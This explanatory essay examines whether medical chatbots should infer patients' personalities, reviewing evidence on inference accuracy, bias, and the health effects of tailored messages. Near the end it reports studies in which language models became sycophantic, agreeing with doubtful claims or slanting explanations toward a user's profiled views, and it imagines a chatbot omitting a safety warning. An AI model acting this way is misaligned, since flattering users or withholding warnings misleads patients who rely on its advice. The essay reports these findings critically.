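In one study, Leung and Urminsky asked people to consider, before searching, how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite search term. This roughly halved the gap in beliefs between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks. Changing the answers had a larger effect. They built one chatbot that gave the most relevant answer to a question about ageing and mental ability, and another that gave a balanced answer of about the same length. The balanced answers led to more positive beliefs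 about ageing, and people rated them just as useful and relevant. The study did not measure whether people's beliefs were correct, but it suggests that a chatbot can broaden its answers without annoying its users.

In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people reported slightly worse experiences of social media when their feeds included added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. People may be more willing to see both sides when they want to know about caffeine than when they are relaxing on Facebook. Patients might or might not welcome both sides, depending on how frightened they are and how much the answer matters to them.

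Another approach is to show people what the system has inferred about them and let them change it. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) describes a political news service built to do this. The service helped people realise they were in a filter bubble. Most then got less extreme news, but some used the controls to make theirs more extreme. Many others moved from one extreme to the centre and got a less diverse selection of articles.

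Friction is also a problem for critics of profiling, because a system seems to need some idea of what a person would have chosen before it can show her something different. Leung and Urminsky's chatbot avoided this by giving everyone a broad answer, which may be enough for most medical questions.

### From doctors' preferences to patients' personalities

A doctor usually knows what she prefers, and she is trained to notice when something is missing. Ruth's profile is a system's guess about her personality. An argument against using the profile also needs claims about error, distortion, manipulation and opacity.

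The guess about a patient's personality may be wrong, but the error does little harm if it only changes how the chatbot greets her. Critics must therefore also show that tailoring distorts advice. Kostick-Quenet's second premise is false for the gentle reply that kept Ruth's warning, so critics need evidence that real systems often give replies more like the one that left the warning out.

Manipulation becomes a greater risk as personality profiles become more accurate. A company that correctly identifies a patient as a worrier could sell her a monitoring subscription by dwelling on her mother's stroke. Profiles can be right often enough to raise a company's sales and still be wrong about many individual patients, so it is consistent to object both to their inaccuracy and to their use in manipulation.

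These harms are harder to detect when patients can't see how the AI has tailored its replies. A radiologist can compare the software's output with the scan, but a patient has nothing to check a reply against. Showing patients their personality profiles would help, but it wouldn't restore a warning that was left out without their knowledge.

Some might go further and say that medical AI should not profile personality at all. Kostick-Quenet does not take this position, but there is a reasonable argument for it. A chatbot can ask Ruth how she wants to hear about the risks. A stored profile would outlast the conversation and could be used for purposes she never agreed to, so if asking gives most of the benefit, there is little reason to create one. This argument doesn't depend on filter bubbles, so the weak evidence about political opinions doesn't count against it.

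The case against personality profiling has practical difficulties. A rule against profiles could leave much of the tailoring in place, since a model can adapt to a patient without recording a label. Some patients can't say what they want, and others might choose to tell a chatbot that they are worriers. The argument also assumes that asking patients what they want works about as well as profiling them. If a trial found that tailoring to traits helped patients more, a complete ban would deprive them of that benefit.

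## How accurately AI can infer a patient's personality

Language models are not good at inferring personality from whatever a person happens to say. They do better when developers train them on data from people who have taken a personality questionnaire, or when the models ask questions designed to reveal traits. A chat about symptoms or medicines normally involves neither, so the studies with the best results are the least relevant to Ruth's chatbot.

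### Checking an inference against a questionnaire

Researchers usually test a model's inferences against a questionnaire, in which participants rate how well statements such as "gets nervous easily" describe them. The model scores the same people from their speech or writing. The correlation between the two sets of scores, r, is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. It doesn't show whether the model's scores are too high or too low overall, so a model that rated everyone one point too neurotic could still reach 1.

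An AI model's personality scores can be reliable (the same each time) without being valid (correct), so a developer who checks only for consistency could wrongly conclude that the software works. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured both. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 50 people's interviews three times, and its extraversion scores hardly changed between runs (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). But across all 518 people with usable questionnaires, the correlation between the model's extraversion scores and their own scores was only 0.04.

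Personality questionnaires can also be wrong, because people may misjudge themselves or describe the person they would like to be. A mismatch between a patient's answers and the AI's inference therefore doesn't prove that the AI is wrong, but a system that rarely matches people's answers needs other evidence that it is accurate.

### Facebook posts and guided chats

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) reports an early test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred personality from the last 200 Facebook status updates of each of 1,000 users, who had also taken a 100-item questionnaire. The models had no special training for the task (zero-shot). Their estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, and at 0.22 to 0.33 for individual traits. Older programs trained on Facebook text had averaged 0.37.

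Later zero-shot results have varied with the text and the instructions. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models, including GPT-4, could tell if each Big Five trait was present in essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. No combination of model and instructions was consistently reliable, and extraversion and neuroticism were among the hardest traits to detect. Adding detailed descriptions of a trait to the instructions made the models more likely to report it. Giving a medical chatbot a detailed description of neuroticism might therefore lead it to label more patients neurotic.

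How accurately AI can infer personality from a conversation depends on the chatbot's task. In an experiment by Peters and colleagues, described by Di Cursi and colleagues, 600 Americans chatted with a bot and GPT-4 estimated their traits. Correlations averaged about 0.44 when the bot's task was to assess the user's personality, and were lowest when it acted as a neutral assistant, which is closer to what most health chatbots do.

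For *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot to assess people's personalities. It held 20 short conversations with each of 33 participants, with openings such as "Tell me about a recent mistake you made", and a second model scored the transcripts. The correlations between its scores and those from a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, with 0.44 for neuroticism. With so few participants, the true correlation for neuroticism could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.7. The method is also much closer to giving a personality test than to inferring traits from a medical conversation.

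Participants rated the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. They did so even for agreeableness and extraversion, on which the two methods gave significantly different scores. So a patient accepting her profile is only weak evidence that it is accurate.

### Why two recent studies disagree

Zhu and colleagues' 2025 study is unusually relevant to medicine because the 555 people interviewed included 254 recruited after an injury or traumatic event and 61 patients with multiple sclerosis, as well as firefighters, students and other adults. They talked about what they had done the day before, a difficulty in their lives, how they were coping, and recent good and bad events. Four models with no special training then estimated their traits.

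The highest correlation was 0.27, for the single statement "tends to be lazy". The highest for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. Correlations were lower for neuroticism, the trait that matters for Ruth, ranging from −0.10 to 0.07 according to the study's supplement, *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025). The models' neuroticism scores were typically wrong by about 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

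Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. Seven commercial models scored people's personalities from daily video diaries or recordings of whatever was on their minds. The agreement between these scores and self-reports equalled or exceeded established benchmarks, such as the usual agreement between people's self-ratings and others' ratings of them.

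According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the study covered just over 160 people and did not itself test the models against friends or family. Those benchmarks came from other research. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the agreement Wright and colleagues found as moderate, its term for correlations between 0.3 and 0.5.

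The results probably differ partly because participants talked about different things. Wright and colleagues' participants could say whatever came to mind, and daily diaries cover ordinary days as well as bad ones. Zhu and colleagues' participants answered set interview questions, several of them about stressful events. Patients' messages to a health chatbot are probably more like the interviews than the diaries, since people tend to write when something is wrong.

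Random error in the questionnaire explains only a small part of the weak correlations. Zhu and colleagues used a questionnaire with only ten statements, two for each trait, and random error in its scores lowers every correlation with them. In their 2026 paper, they estimate its reliability for conscientiousness at 0.69. The standard correction, dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability, raises the best result from 0.25 to 0.30. For neuroticism, the correction makes almost no difference because the correlations were already close to zero.

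Training made a much larger difference. In the 2026 study, which used the same interviews, GPT-5 mini's best result without training was 0.16, for conscientiousness. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The trained model reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and about 0.4 for neuroticism, but still failed on openness. The interviews evidently contained information that the untrained models did not use.

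But the 0.72 may overstate the trained model's accuracy. It is slightly higher than the expected agreement between that short questionnaire and another equally good one. The sample combined five groups who answered different questions, so if the groups also differed in their average traits, the model could have gained accuracy by recognising who was a firefighter and who was a student. The test also used only about 100 people.

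Other research supports the point that training helps models infer personality. In *Language-Based AI Modeling of Personality Traits and Pathology from Life Narrative Interviews*, Oltmanns and colleagues (2025) trained models on interviews with 1,409 older adults in St. Louis, averaging 20 minutes each. The models' scores correlated with results from a fuller questionnaire at above 0.40, and ratings by people who knew the participants also supported the scores. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that agreement with self-reports rose with more customised training, and that zero-shot models performed worst.

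A health company could train a model this way if it first collected questionnaires from hundreds of patients. To learn about one patient, it would be simpler to give her the ten statements.

Wright and colleagues also got their best results by averaging the scores of several models. Averaging cancels out errors that differ between models but leaves the errors they share. In Zhu and colleagues' 2025 study, three models' ratings of neuroticism agreed fairly closely (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but none matched the participants' own ratings, so averaging them would have made the results more consistent but still wrong.

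Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, and these may infer personality more accurately. But newer models aren't always better at this task. In the 2025 study, GPT-5 mini's correlation for conscientiousness was 0.20, slightly below GPT-4.1 mini's 0.25.

A stronger model would also need enough text. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below 0.06. The first 1,000 words produced the best correlations in that comparison. Ruth's messages might add up to only a few hundred words.

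### What the correlations mean for Ruth

A correlation can be turned into the chance of putting a patient in the correct half of the population. Suppose that inferred scores and questionnaire scores both follow bell curves and are jointly normal, which is roughly true at best. The chance that both scores fall on the same side of the median is then

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. To see why, treat the inferred score as a mixture of the questionnaire score and unrelated noise, and plot people on a chart with the questionnaire score on one axis and the noise on the other. People are spread evenly in every direction around the centre. One line through the centre separates people above and below the questionnaire median, and another does the same for the inferred score. The lines cross at an angle of arccos(r), and the two scores disagree only for people in the wedges between them.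 Those wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the circle, and the rest is the formula above.

At r = 0.27 the chance is about 59%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. At r = 0.5, the top of the moderate range, it is 67%. These are the results for neuroticism:

| Study | What the AI used | r for neuroticism | Chance of the correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook updates; GPT-4, untrained | 0.29 | 59% |
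| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Interviews; four untrained models | −0.10 to 0.07 | 47% to 52% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Interviews; GPT-4.1 mini, trained | 0.40 to 0.42 | 63% to 64% |
| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 guided chats; Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 0.44 | 65% |

Many of these mistakes would involve people near the middle, for whom being put in the wrong half matters little. But Ruth's chatbot has labelled her "high in neuroticism", which suggests more than being above average. Suppose the system gives that label to the fifth of patients with the highest inferred scores. On the same assumptions, fewer than half of them would be in the top fifth on the questionnaire (about 32% if r were 0.27, and about 44% if r were 0.5).

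Wright and colleagues' models inferred personality about as well as people who know the person, and people misjudge each other too. That is a fair defence of using AI in research on large groups, but it is less convincing for a single patient, because a stored label may be harder to correct than a doctor's first impression.

### When illness looks like personality

Illness makes personality harder to infer, because it changes how people feel and behave. A patient in pain may write curtly and seem disagreeable, and someone too exhausted to keep appointments may seem careless. Depression can make a sociable person seem introverted, and fear can make a normally calm person seem neurotic.

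In their 2025 study, Zhu and colleagues suggest that models mistake such temporary states for traits. One student described a week of sorority recruitment events, meals with friends and group activities. GPT-5 mini scored her extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, even though its written reasoning included a warning that recruitment week strongly shapes behaviour and mood. Her own answers gave 2.0. The model also scored her neuroticism at 3.5, when her answers gave 4.5, and the busy, cheerful week may have hidden her tendency to worry. One case can't show how often this happens, and the researchers offer the confusion of states with traits only as a partial explanation for their results.

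The personality scores from Wright and colleagues' models also predicted mental health outcomes, including, according to the University of Michigan, whether people had a diagnosis. The models may have detected traits that make people vulnerable to illness. They may also have detected the illness itself, in which case a label meant to describe a patient's lasting character would partly describe her depression.

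Agreement between the AI and a questionnaire doesn't show that the AI has measured personality, because a patient's mood can affect both. Zhu and colleagues' participants filled in the questionnaire in the same session as the interview. Someone who is miserable that day may sound neurotic and also rate herself as neurotic, so the two scores would match because of a temporary mood. A better test would score the same patients while they were ill and again after they recovered.

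Zhu and colleagues recommend combining evidence from several conversations. That should reduce errors caused by a bad day, but it would help less with those caused by an illness that lasts for months. Even many messages may give an unbalanced picture if a patient opens the chatbot only when she is worried. All of Ruth's messages this month are about health problems, and most people would sound anxious if judged only by messages like these. Her doctor could ask whether she has always been a worrier or whether this is new.

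### Who gets the wrong label

Errors may also be larger for some groups than others. In Peters and Matz's Facebook study, both models made larger errors for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, while GPT-4 made larger errors for women on extraversion. Women scored higher than men on neuroticism in the questionnaires, but the models' scores showed no significant difference.

Within each sex, however, the correlations were about equally strong, so the models could rank men against other men about as well as women against other women. The problem arises when a system applies one cut-off to everybody, such as labelling any score above 4 "high".

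The evidence on age is weaker. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on two traits and smaller errors on a third, while GPT-4 showed no difference. The users' average age was 24, and "older" meant the older half, so the results provide very little evidence about how accurately either model would infer a 61-year-old woman's personality.

Race is a clearer concern. *Black and White Older Adults and Language-Based AI Modeling of Personality* examined the models trained on the St. Louis interviews. Some predicted well for both groups, but others, including the one for extraversion, did worse for Black participants. The average predictions for several traits also differed slightly to moderately between the groups. The researchers knew of only one earlier study of this kind of bias, so an absence of complaints isn't evidence that a company's system is fair.

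Studies in languages other than English have found that models tend to give high scores. Di Cursi and colleagues describe an experiment with 155 Czech participants in which GPT-4 often rated people "high" on a trait and rarely "low". Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reports that chatbots reading self-descriptions in German rated the writers' openness and self-esteem higher than human readers did. Neither experiment shows that the language caused the high scores, since Zhu and colleagues' models also gave too many high scores to Americans speaking English.

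The errors vary in direction, which makes them hard to correct. The models given Facebook updates tended to underestimate conscientiousness and agreeableness, while those given interviews overestimated both. Adjusting a system using one kind of text could make it less accurate on another, so a health company would have to test its system on its own patients' conversations, and separately for each group of patients it serves.

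## Whether tailoring to personality improves health

An accurate personality profile helps a patient only if she does better with advice fitted to it. Researchers have looked for that benefit at four stages: whether people like a tailored message, whether they intend to act on it, whether they do act, and whether their health improves. Most of the research on AI has measured only the first two. The trials that followed people for years mostly tested help from a therapist or counsellor.

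### Liking a message

The best-known positive result comes from advertising. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven experiments with 1,788 people. In one, 120 participants filled in a Big Five questionnaire and compared iPhone adverts that GPT-3 had written for opposite ends of a trait, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". Preference for the extravert's advert rose by 0.40 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in extraversion. The figures for openness and conscientiousness were 0.36 and 0.29, and agreeableness made no clear difference.

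The researchers repeated the experiment with 471 people. They told one group that an AI had written the adverts, told another that the AI had also tailored them to different personalities, and told the rest neither. The effects were smaller this time (0.16 to 0.29), but neither disclosure changed them detectably. This suggests that tailoring could still work when people know about it. However, participants learned only that the adverts suited different kinds of people, not that a company had worked out their own traits from their private messages. Learning that might well put a patient off.

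Only one of the experiments included a health message. Its 192 participants compared two appeals to exercise more, one written for people who pursue gains and one for people who try to prevent losses. This difference, called regulatory focus, is not a Big Five trait. The effect of matching the appeal to the person was 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance.

Matz and colleagues left out neuroticism because they reasoned that a message written for emotionally stable people would also appeal to worriers. If that is right, a chatbot can give everyone that message without finding out who the worriers are.

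*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026) studied messages about physical activity, a topic closer to medicine, and its results are less encouraging. Ninety adults each described five moments from the past week, and GPT-4o wrote messages it might have sent them at those moments. Half the versions of the system received the person's Big Five scores from a short questionnaire. Participants rated 2,345 messages for qualities such as relevance, appropriateness and professionalism. Including the scores made no detectable difference to how they rated individual messages.

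People who happened to receive a larger share of trait-based messages did give higher ratings overall, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale between the lowest and highest shares. The researchers suggest that tailoring may build rapport gradually, but the evidence for this is thin. The share ranged only from 40% to 57%, and it depended on when the model sent messages, not on random assignment. Participants were also looking back on a past week and had not used the system over time. If single trait-based messages were no better, it is hard to see why receiving a few more of them would improve people's opinion of the rest.

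### Intending to act

Matz and colleagues also asked people how much they would pay. In one experiment, people who saw the iPhone advert aimed at extraverts would spend $33 more on the phone for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion. But in a preregistered experiment, in which each of 320 people saw only one version of the advert, matching it to their personality improved their ratings of it and had no clear effect on the price they would pay.

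The last experiment compared tailored adverts with ordinary ones. ChatGPT wrote an advert for each of 297 people based on their most pronounced trait in a questionnaire they had completed months earlier. People who first saw a tailored advert for a weekend in Rome said they would spend $117 more than people who first saw a generic one. Tailored adverts for trainers had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that there is more to personalise in a trip than in a pair of shoes. If so, there may also be more to tailor in a conversation about living with diabetes than in a reminder to take a pill.

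In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) tested messages recommending an influenza vaccine or a smartwatch. GPT-4 wrote versions for people high and low in openness and in conscientiousness, and 189 adults in China said which version in each pair was more persuasive, improved their attitude more, and made them more likely to act. The researchers compared the preferences of people above and below the median on each trait, and reported the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations (d). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

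Only one of the four combinations of trait and product had a significant effect. Conscientious people preferred the vaccine message written for conscientious people more strongly than others did, with d between 0.64 and 0.72 on the three questions. Openness had no significant effect for either product, and conscientiousness had none for the smartwatch.

When Xu and colleagues reread the messages, they noticed that GPT-4 had changed the substance as well as the style. The smartwatch advert for less open people listed health data, calls and payments. The one for open people described "a timepiece of art" and gave much less information about what the watch does. Participants were therefore comparing a strong argument with a weak one, which could hide any effect of personality.

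In a second experiment, with 219 people, the researchers told GPT-4 which features every version had to mention. Matching had significant effects in nearly all conditions, with d between 0.32 and 0.45. The vaccine effect was smaller than in the first experiment, so differences in substance may have inflated it there. A third experiment, with 210 people and products such as music festivals and bottled water, found effects in 16 of 18 comparisons. These results suggest that a medical AI system can keep the facts fixed, vary only the style, and still suit people better.

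The same experiments also show how a matching effect can mislead a designer. In the second, participants overall preferred the vaccine message that presented vaccination as the responsible choice, by about 0.48 standard deviations. The more and less conscientious halves differed in this preference by at most 0.45. If the halves were about equal in size, the less conscientious half was roughly 0.2 below the overall average, so it still preferred the responsible message by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A system that matched messages to personality would have sent these people the message about a quick jab that saves trouble later, which they liked less.

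Xu and colleagues call this a topic stereotype, meaning that people share an idea of how a subject should sound, whatever their own personality. These shared preferences were often stronger than the effects of matching messages to personality. A developer who wants better vaccine messages might gain more by finding the message most people prefer than by profiling users. None of these experiments recorded whether anybody got vaccinated.

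### Acting

People can like a message but still ignore it. For *Can Personalization Persuade?*, Jankovič, Kolenik and Pejović (2022) gave 27 volunteers in their twenties an app for setting their own goals and tasks. The app used a ten-item questionnaire to identify each person's most pronounced Big Five trait. For two weeks it sent notifications about the tasks, about half written in advance for that trait and the rest generic.

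The volunteers rated the tailored notifications 3.71 out of 5 for motivation and the ordinary ones 3.66. They finished 38% of tasks on time with tailored notifications and 35% with ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the deadlines, the figures were 79% and 80%, respectively.

For neurotic users, the notifications stressed uncertainty, danger and threats. Jankovič and colleagues took this approach from earlier research on advertising, while Matz and colleagues expected neurotic people to welcome calm messages. So the two teams could have agreed that Ruth is high in neuroticism and still sent her opposite messages. In Jankovič and colleagues' small study, neurotic users rated the tailored notifications slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

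Other field trials have tested AI coaches that adapt to a person's circumstances rather than their personality traits. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) built an exercise app with a chatbot that asks about users' goals, motivation and daily constraints, and uses the answers to plan activities with them. They randomly assigned 54 people to the full app or to a version without the language model. After four weeks, people with the chatbot enjoyed exercise more, believed more strongly that it was doing them good, and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. They had also spent more than five times as long in the app, but showed no advantage in physical activity. The number of people who met the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled in both groups.

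Jörke and colleagues suggest that a change in attitude may come before a lasting change in behaviour. This is possible, but a four-week trial is too short to show it.

In Toronto, another 54 people received daily messages about exercise for four weeks (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*). They completed a Big Five questionnaire at the start, but the system tailored its messages to their daily reports of mood, stress and confidence and the few words they wrote about their situation. Participants found messages from a language model more helpful than fixed templates, and interviews suggested that they mainly wanted the reply to acknowledge what they had just written. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, analysed data from what appear to be the same participants and found little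 evidence of a lasting change in motivation, though only 28 people completed the final questionnaire.

In much larger trials, run before language models existed, a computer program asked people about a habit such as smoking, exercise or diet and put together advice from their answers. Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi pooled 88 such studies in *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (2010) and found an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations on behaviour. Lustria and colleagues (2013) combined 40 studies of tailored web programmes, with 20,180 people, and found an effect of 0.14 compared with untailored material.

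Computer-tailored programs can change what people do by a small amount, which could still matter across a large population. But these programs mostly tailored to a person's current habits, beliefs and readiness to change. Their results support a chatbot that asks a patient whether she has ever stopped taking a medicine and why, but not one that classes her as neurotic.

The recent trials were too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.17. A trial needs about 540 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of doing so. The exercise app trial had 54 people in total, and the notification study had 27. The notification study could easily have missed a small benefit or a small harm from tailoring to traits.

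### Getting better

The most ambitious test of matching patients to treatments was Project MATCH, a US trial whose main results appeared in 1997. Its researchers randomly assigned 1,726 people with alcohol problems to one of three talking treatments: cognitive behavioural therapy, a programme based on the twelve steps of Alcoholics Anonymous, or a shorter therapy meant to build motivation. They had predicted which patients would do best with which treatment, using ten main characteristics, including the severity of psychiatric symptoms, motivation and antisocial personality.

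Patients drank much less after all three treatments, but matching patients to treatments by their characteristics added almost nothing. Of the ten characteristics, only psychiatric severity clearly supported a prediction. Patients with few psychiatric symptoms had more days without alcohol after the twelve-step programme than after cognitive behavioural therapy, but only if they had not just left hospital or day treatment.

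Matching worked better for one trait on a secondary list, with anger-prone outpatients doing best in the motivational therapy, in which the therapist avoids confrontation. Three years later they were sober on about 76% of days, compared with 66% for angry patients given the other treatments. With so many predictions tested, a few should succeed by chance, although this one held up at both the one-year and three-year follow-ups.

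Research on psychotherapy offers some support for the result on anger. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* (Beutler, Edwards and Someah, 2018) covers 13 studies with 1,208 patients on reactance, the tendency to resist being told what to do. Patients high in reactance did better with less directive therapists, and those low in it did better with more directive ones. The effect was large (d = 0.79). *Fitting psychotherapy to patient coping style* (Beutler and colleagues, 2018) covers 18 studies with 1,947 patients. People who tend to blame themselves and dwell on their problems gained more from therapy aimed at insight, and people who act out or blame others gained more from therapy aimed at symptoms and skills (d = 0.60).

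These are the largest effects in this field, and a chatbot could easily adapt to a patient's reactance by changing how firmly it tells them what to do. The findings warrant caution, though, partly because Beutler helped develop the matching system that the analyses support. In some of the studies, researchers rated how directive therapists had been instead of assigning patients to a directive or non-directive one, so a therapist may have become pushier because the patient was doing badly. A therapist can also see a patient bristle and back off, regardless of the patient's questionnaire score.

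The strongest evidence that personality-based help can prevent illness comes from PreVenture, a school programme developed by the psychologist Patricia Conrod and colleagues. Pupils complete a 23-item questionnaire on four traits linked to drinking and drug use: anxiety sensitivity (fear of the feelings that come with anxiety), hopelessness, impulsivity and sensation seeking. Those who score well above their school's average on a trait can join a group for it. In two 90-minute sessions, the group discusses how the trait affects members' thoughts and behaviour and practises ways of coping with it.

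In the Canadian trial, 31 schools in and around Montreal either ran the programme or continued their usual drug education, and 1,669 pupils aged about 13 had a high score on at least one trait. In the schools with the programme, the yearly rise in substance use disorders was 35% smaller, and at year five pupils were 21% less likely to screen positive for one, as Psychiatric News (2025) reports. Lynch, Stewart and Conrod (2025), in *Selective Personality-Targeted Intervention and the Escalation of Substance Use During Adolescence*, looked at individual substances over four years:

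| Substance | Yearly growth in the odds of heavier use, compared with usual drug education | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 8% slower | 0% to 15% slower |
| Cannabis | 25% slower | 14% to 34% slower |
| Tobacco | 21% slower | 4% to 35% slower |
| Two or more illicit drugs, monthly | 44% slower | 11% to 65% slower |
| Opioids without a prescription | 5% slower | 30% slower to 31% faster |

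These are good results for three hours of group work, but the most striking figure should be read cautiously. In the researchers' model, pupils in the PreVenture schools started with higher odds of using several illicit drugs, so those odds may have grown more slowly partly because they were already high. About a third of pupils had also dropped out of the study by the last survey, and all the outcomes were self-reported.

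The longest follow-up, from Australia, provides weaker evidence. Newton, Debenham and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Selective Personality-Targeted Alcohol Use Prevention on 7-Year Alcohol-Related Outcomes*, followed 438 pupils from 14 schools to the age of about 20. The odds of harm from drinking, such as getting into fights or neglecting responsibilities, fell by 19% a year relative to the control group. Binge drinking did not differ clearly between the groups. However, the groups differed from the start: 81% of the PreVenture pupils were boys, compared with 36% of the control group, and 22% had already reported harm from drinking, compared with 11%. Newton and colleagues adjusted for sex in further analyses. Only 168 of the 438 pupils answered the question about binge drinking at seven years, and statistical adjustment cannot recover the missing answers.

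Other trials had similar results. *A Review of Personality-Targeted Interventions for Prevention of Substance Misuse* (Edalati and Conrod, 2019) reports that all five earlier PreVenture trials with adolescents reduced drinking on at least one measure, although the measures and length of follow-up varied. Conrod took part in most of this research, so trials by independent teams would strengthen the evidence more than another from the same group.

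### What the successful programmes have in common

PreVenture improved pupils' health, but the Canadian and Australian results don't show that matching pupils to groups by personality was the reason. The control schools carried on with ordinary drug education. Besides being matched, PreVenture pupils learned coping skills in a small group and got attention from a trained adult, which might have helped them whichever group they had joined. A fairer test would deliberately put some participants in a group that didn't match their personality.

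In a trial published in 2000, Conrod and colleagues tested whether matching treatment to personality helped 243 women who misused alcohol or drugs. *Personality-Targeted Interventions for Substance Use and Misuse* (Conrod, 2016) counts it among eight randomised trials of this approach. Each woman had a single 90-minute session that was either designed for her personality and her reasons for using drugs, designed for a different personality, or made up of a motivational film and a supportive talk. Six months later, only the matched session had reduced problem use more than the film and talk. This is the best evidence that the match itself can matter, though it comes from one trial of moderate size.

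Several features of these programmes would be missing from a chatbot that quietly infers Ruth's personality.

The programmes measured traits with a questionnaire. If traits were inferred instead, errors would reduce any benefit. Suppose a matched message helps a patient as much as a mismatched one harms her. At a correlation of 0.27, which puts about 59% of patients in the correct half of the population, 41 would lose for every 59 who gained, so the average benefit would be 18% of what perfect labels would give. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be about a third. If a mismatch did no harm, less of the benefit would be lost, but a questionnaire would still do better than inference.

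PreVenture also rests on an account of how each trait leads to illness. An anxious teenager may drink to calm down and a sensation seeker may drink for excitement, so the anxious group works on catastrophic thinking and the other group on boredom. The programme tailors what each group learns and hardly depends on tone. A developer of a statin chatbot would need a similar account. For instance, worriers might give up statins because they take every ache for muscle damage, and explaining which aches matter might prevent this. Researchers could test that idea, but the instruction "be gentle with neurotic users" gives them much less to test because it does not specify what should improve for the patient.

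Pupils in PreVenture also know which trait they are working on, because the sessions are about it. They can object that a description doesn't fit them, or use it to notice their own habits. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, instructed GPT-4 to hide from readers that the message was personalised. The disclosure experiment with iPhone adverts suggests that tailoring can work without secrecy. Openness may even be part of why PreVenture works, although nobody seems to have tested a version that conceals the trait.

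Finally, people led the sessions. In Canada they were school counsellors with three days of training and at least four hours of supervision, and in Australia they were clinical psychologists. A person can notice that a pupil is in the wrong group. The older computer programs show that tailored advice can work without a person delivering it, but their effects were small and are hard to compare with those of therapy because the patients, problems and outcomes all differ. The successful programmes combined measurement, a theory of the illness, openness and human contact, so their results can't show which of these a medical AI could do without.

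### The missing trial

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have tested a medical AI tailored to inferred personality traits on a clinical outcome, such as blood pressure, relapse or hospital admissions. None of the closest studies meets all of these conditions. The studies of trait-based exercise messages and notifications used questionnaires to assess personality, and measured ratings or completed tasks. The exercise coaches did not tailor to traits, and PreVenture did not use AI. The Google DeepMind trial also used a questionnaire, and its AI gave advice about relationships.

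A useful trial would randomly assign patients to an AI that matches its style to their inferred traits, one that deliberately mismatches it, one that uses the same style for everyone, or one that asks patients what they prefer. Every version would have to give the same facts and warnings, or the result could reflect a difference in content, as in the first smartwatch experiment.

Such a trial would have to be very large. If perfect matching had an effect of 0.17, as the older computer programs did, and the system sorted only 59% of patients correctly, the average effect would shrink to about 0.03. Detecting that would take around 17,000 patients in each group. The companies that make the big consumer assistants have enough users to run one.

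## How tailoring can distort medical advice

Nobody has shown that tailoring to personality improves patients' health, so even a modest risk of worse advice counts against it. Ruth's chatbot could go wrong in four ways. It might misjudge her personality, or correctly identify her as a worrier but assume she is typical of worriers. It might leave out a fact while softening its tone. Or it might agree with her when it should correct her. Few researchers have tested for these errors using personality traits. Most have varied the wording of a message, the patient's age or sex, her stated preference, or what the model knew about her, so their results bear only indirectly on personality.

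### A wrong label

Suppose Ruth is a calm person who has had a bad month, and the chatbot takes her for an anxious one, a mistake that current systems could easily make. It would then leave out the warning about muscle damage, even though she would have taken it calmly. A system that mistakes an anxious patient for a calm one might give her a bare list of rare side effects, and she might refuse a drug that would have helped her.

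A wrong profile may be less likely than a correct one to make a model agree with its user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, each written to get the model to endorse a doubtful claim. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

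In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models slanted their explanations towards a user's political views only when they had correctly inferred those views. More accurate profiles might therefore prevent some errors and cause others. However, neither study counted missing warnings, and a wrong label could still lead a model to leave out the warning Ruth needs.

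### A correct label and a stereotype

Suppose that Ruth really is a worrier. She starts the statin, and three weeks later she tells the chatbot that her thighs are painful and weak. Her neuroticism doesn't affect whether she should call her doctor, but a system that has it on record might attribute the pain to worry.

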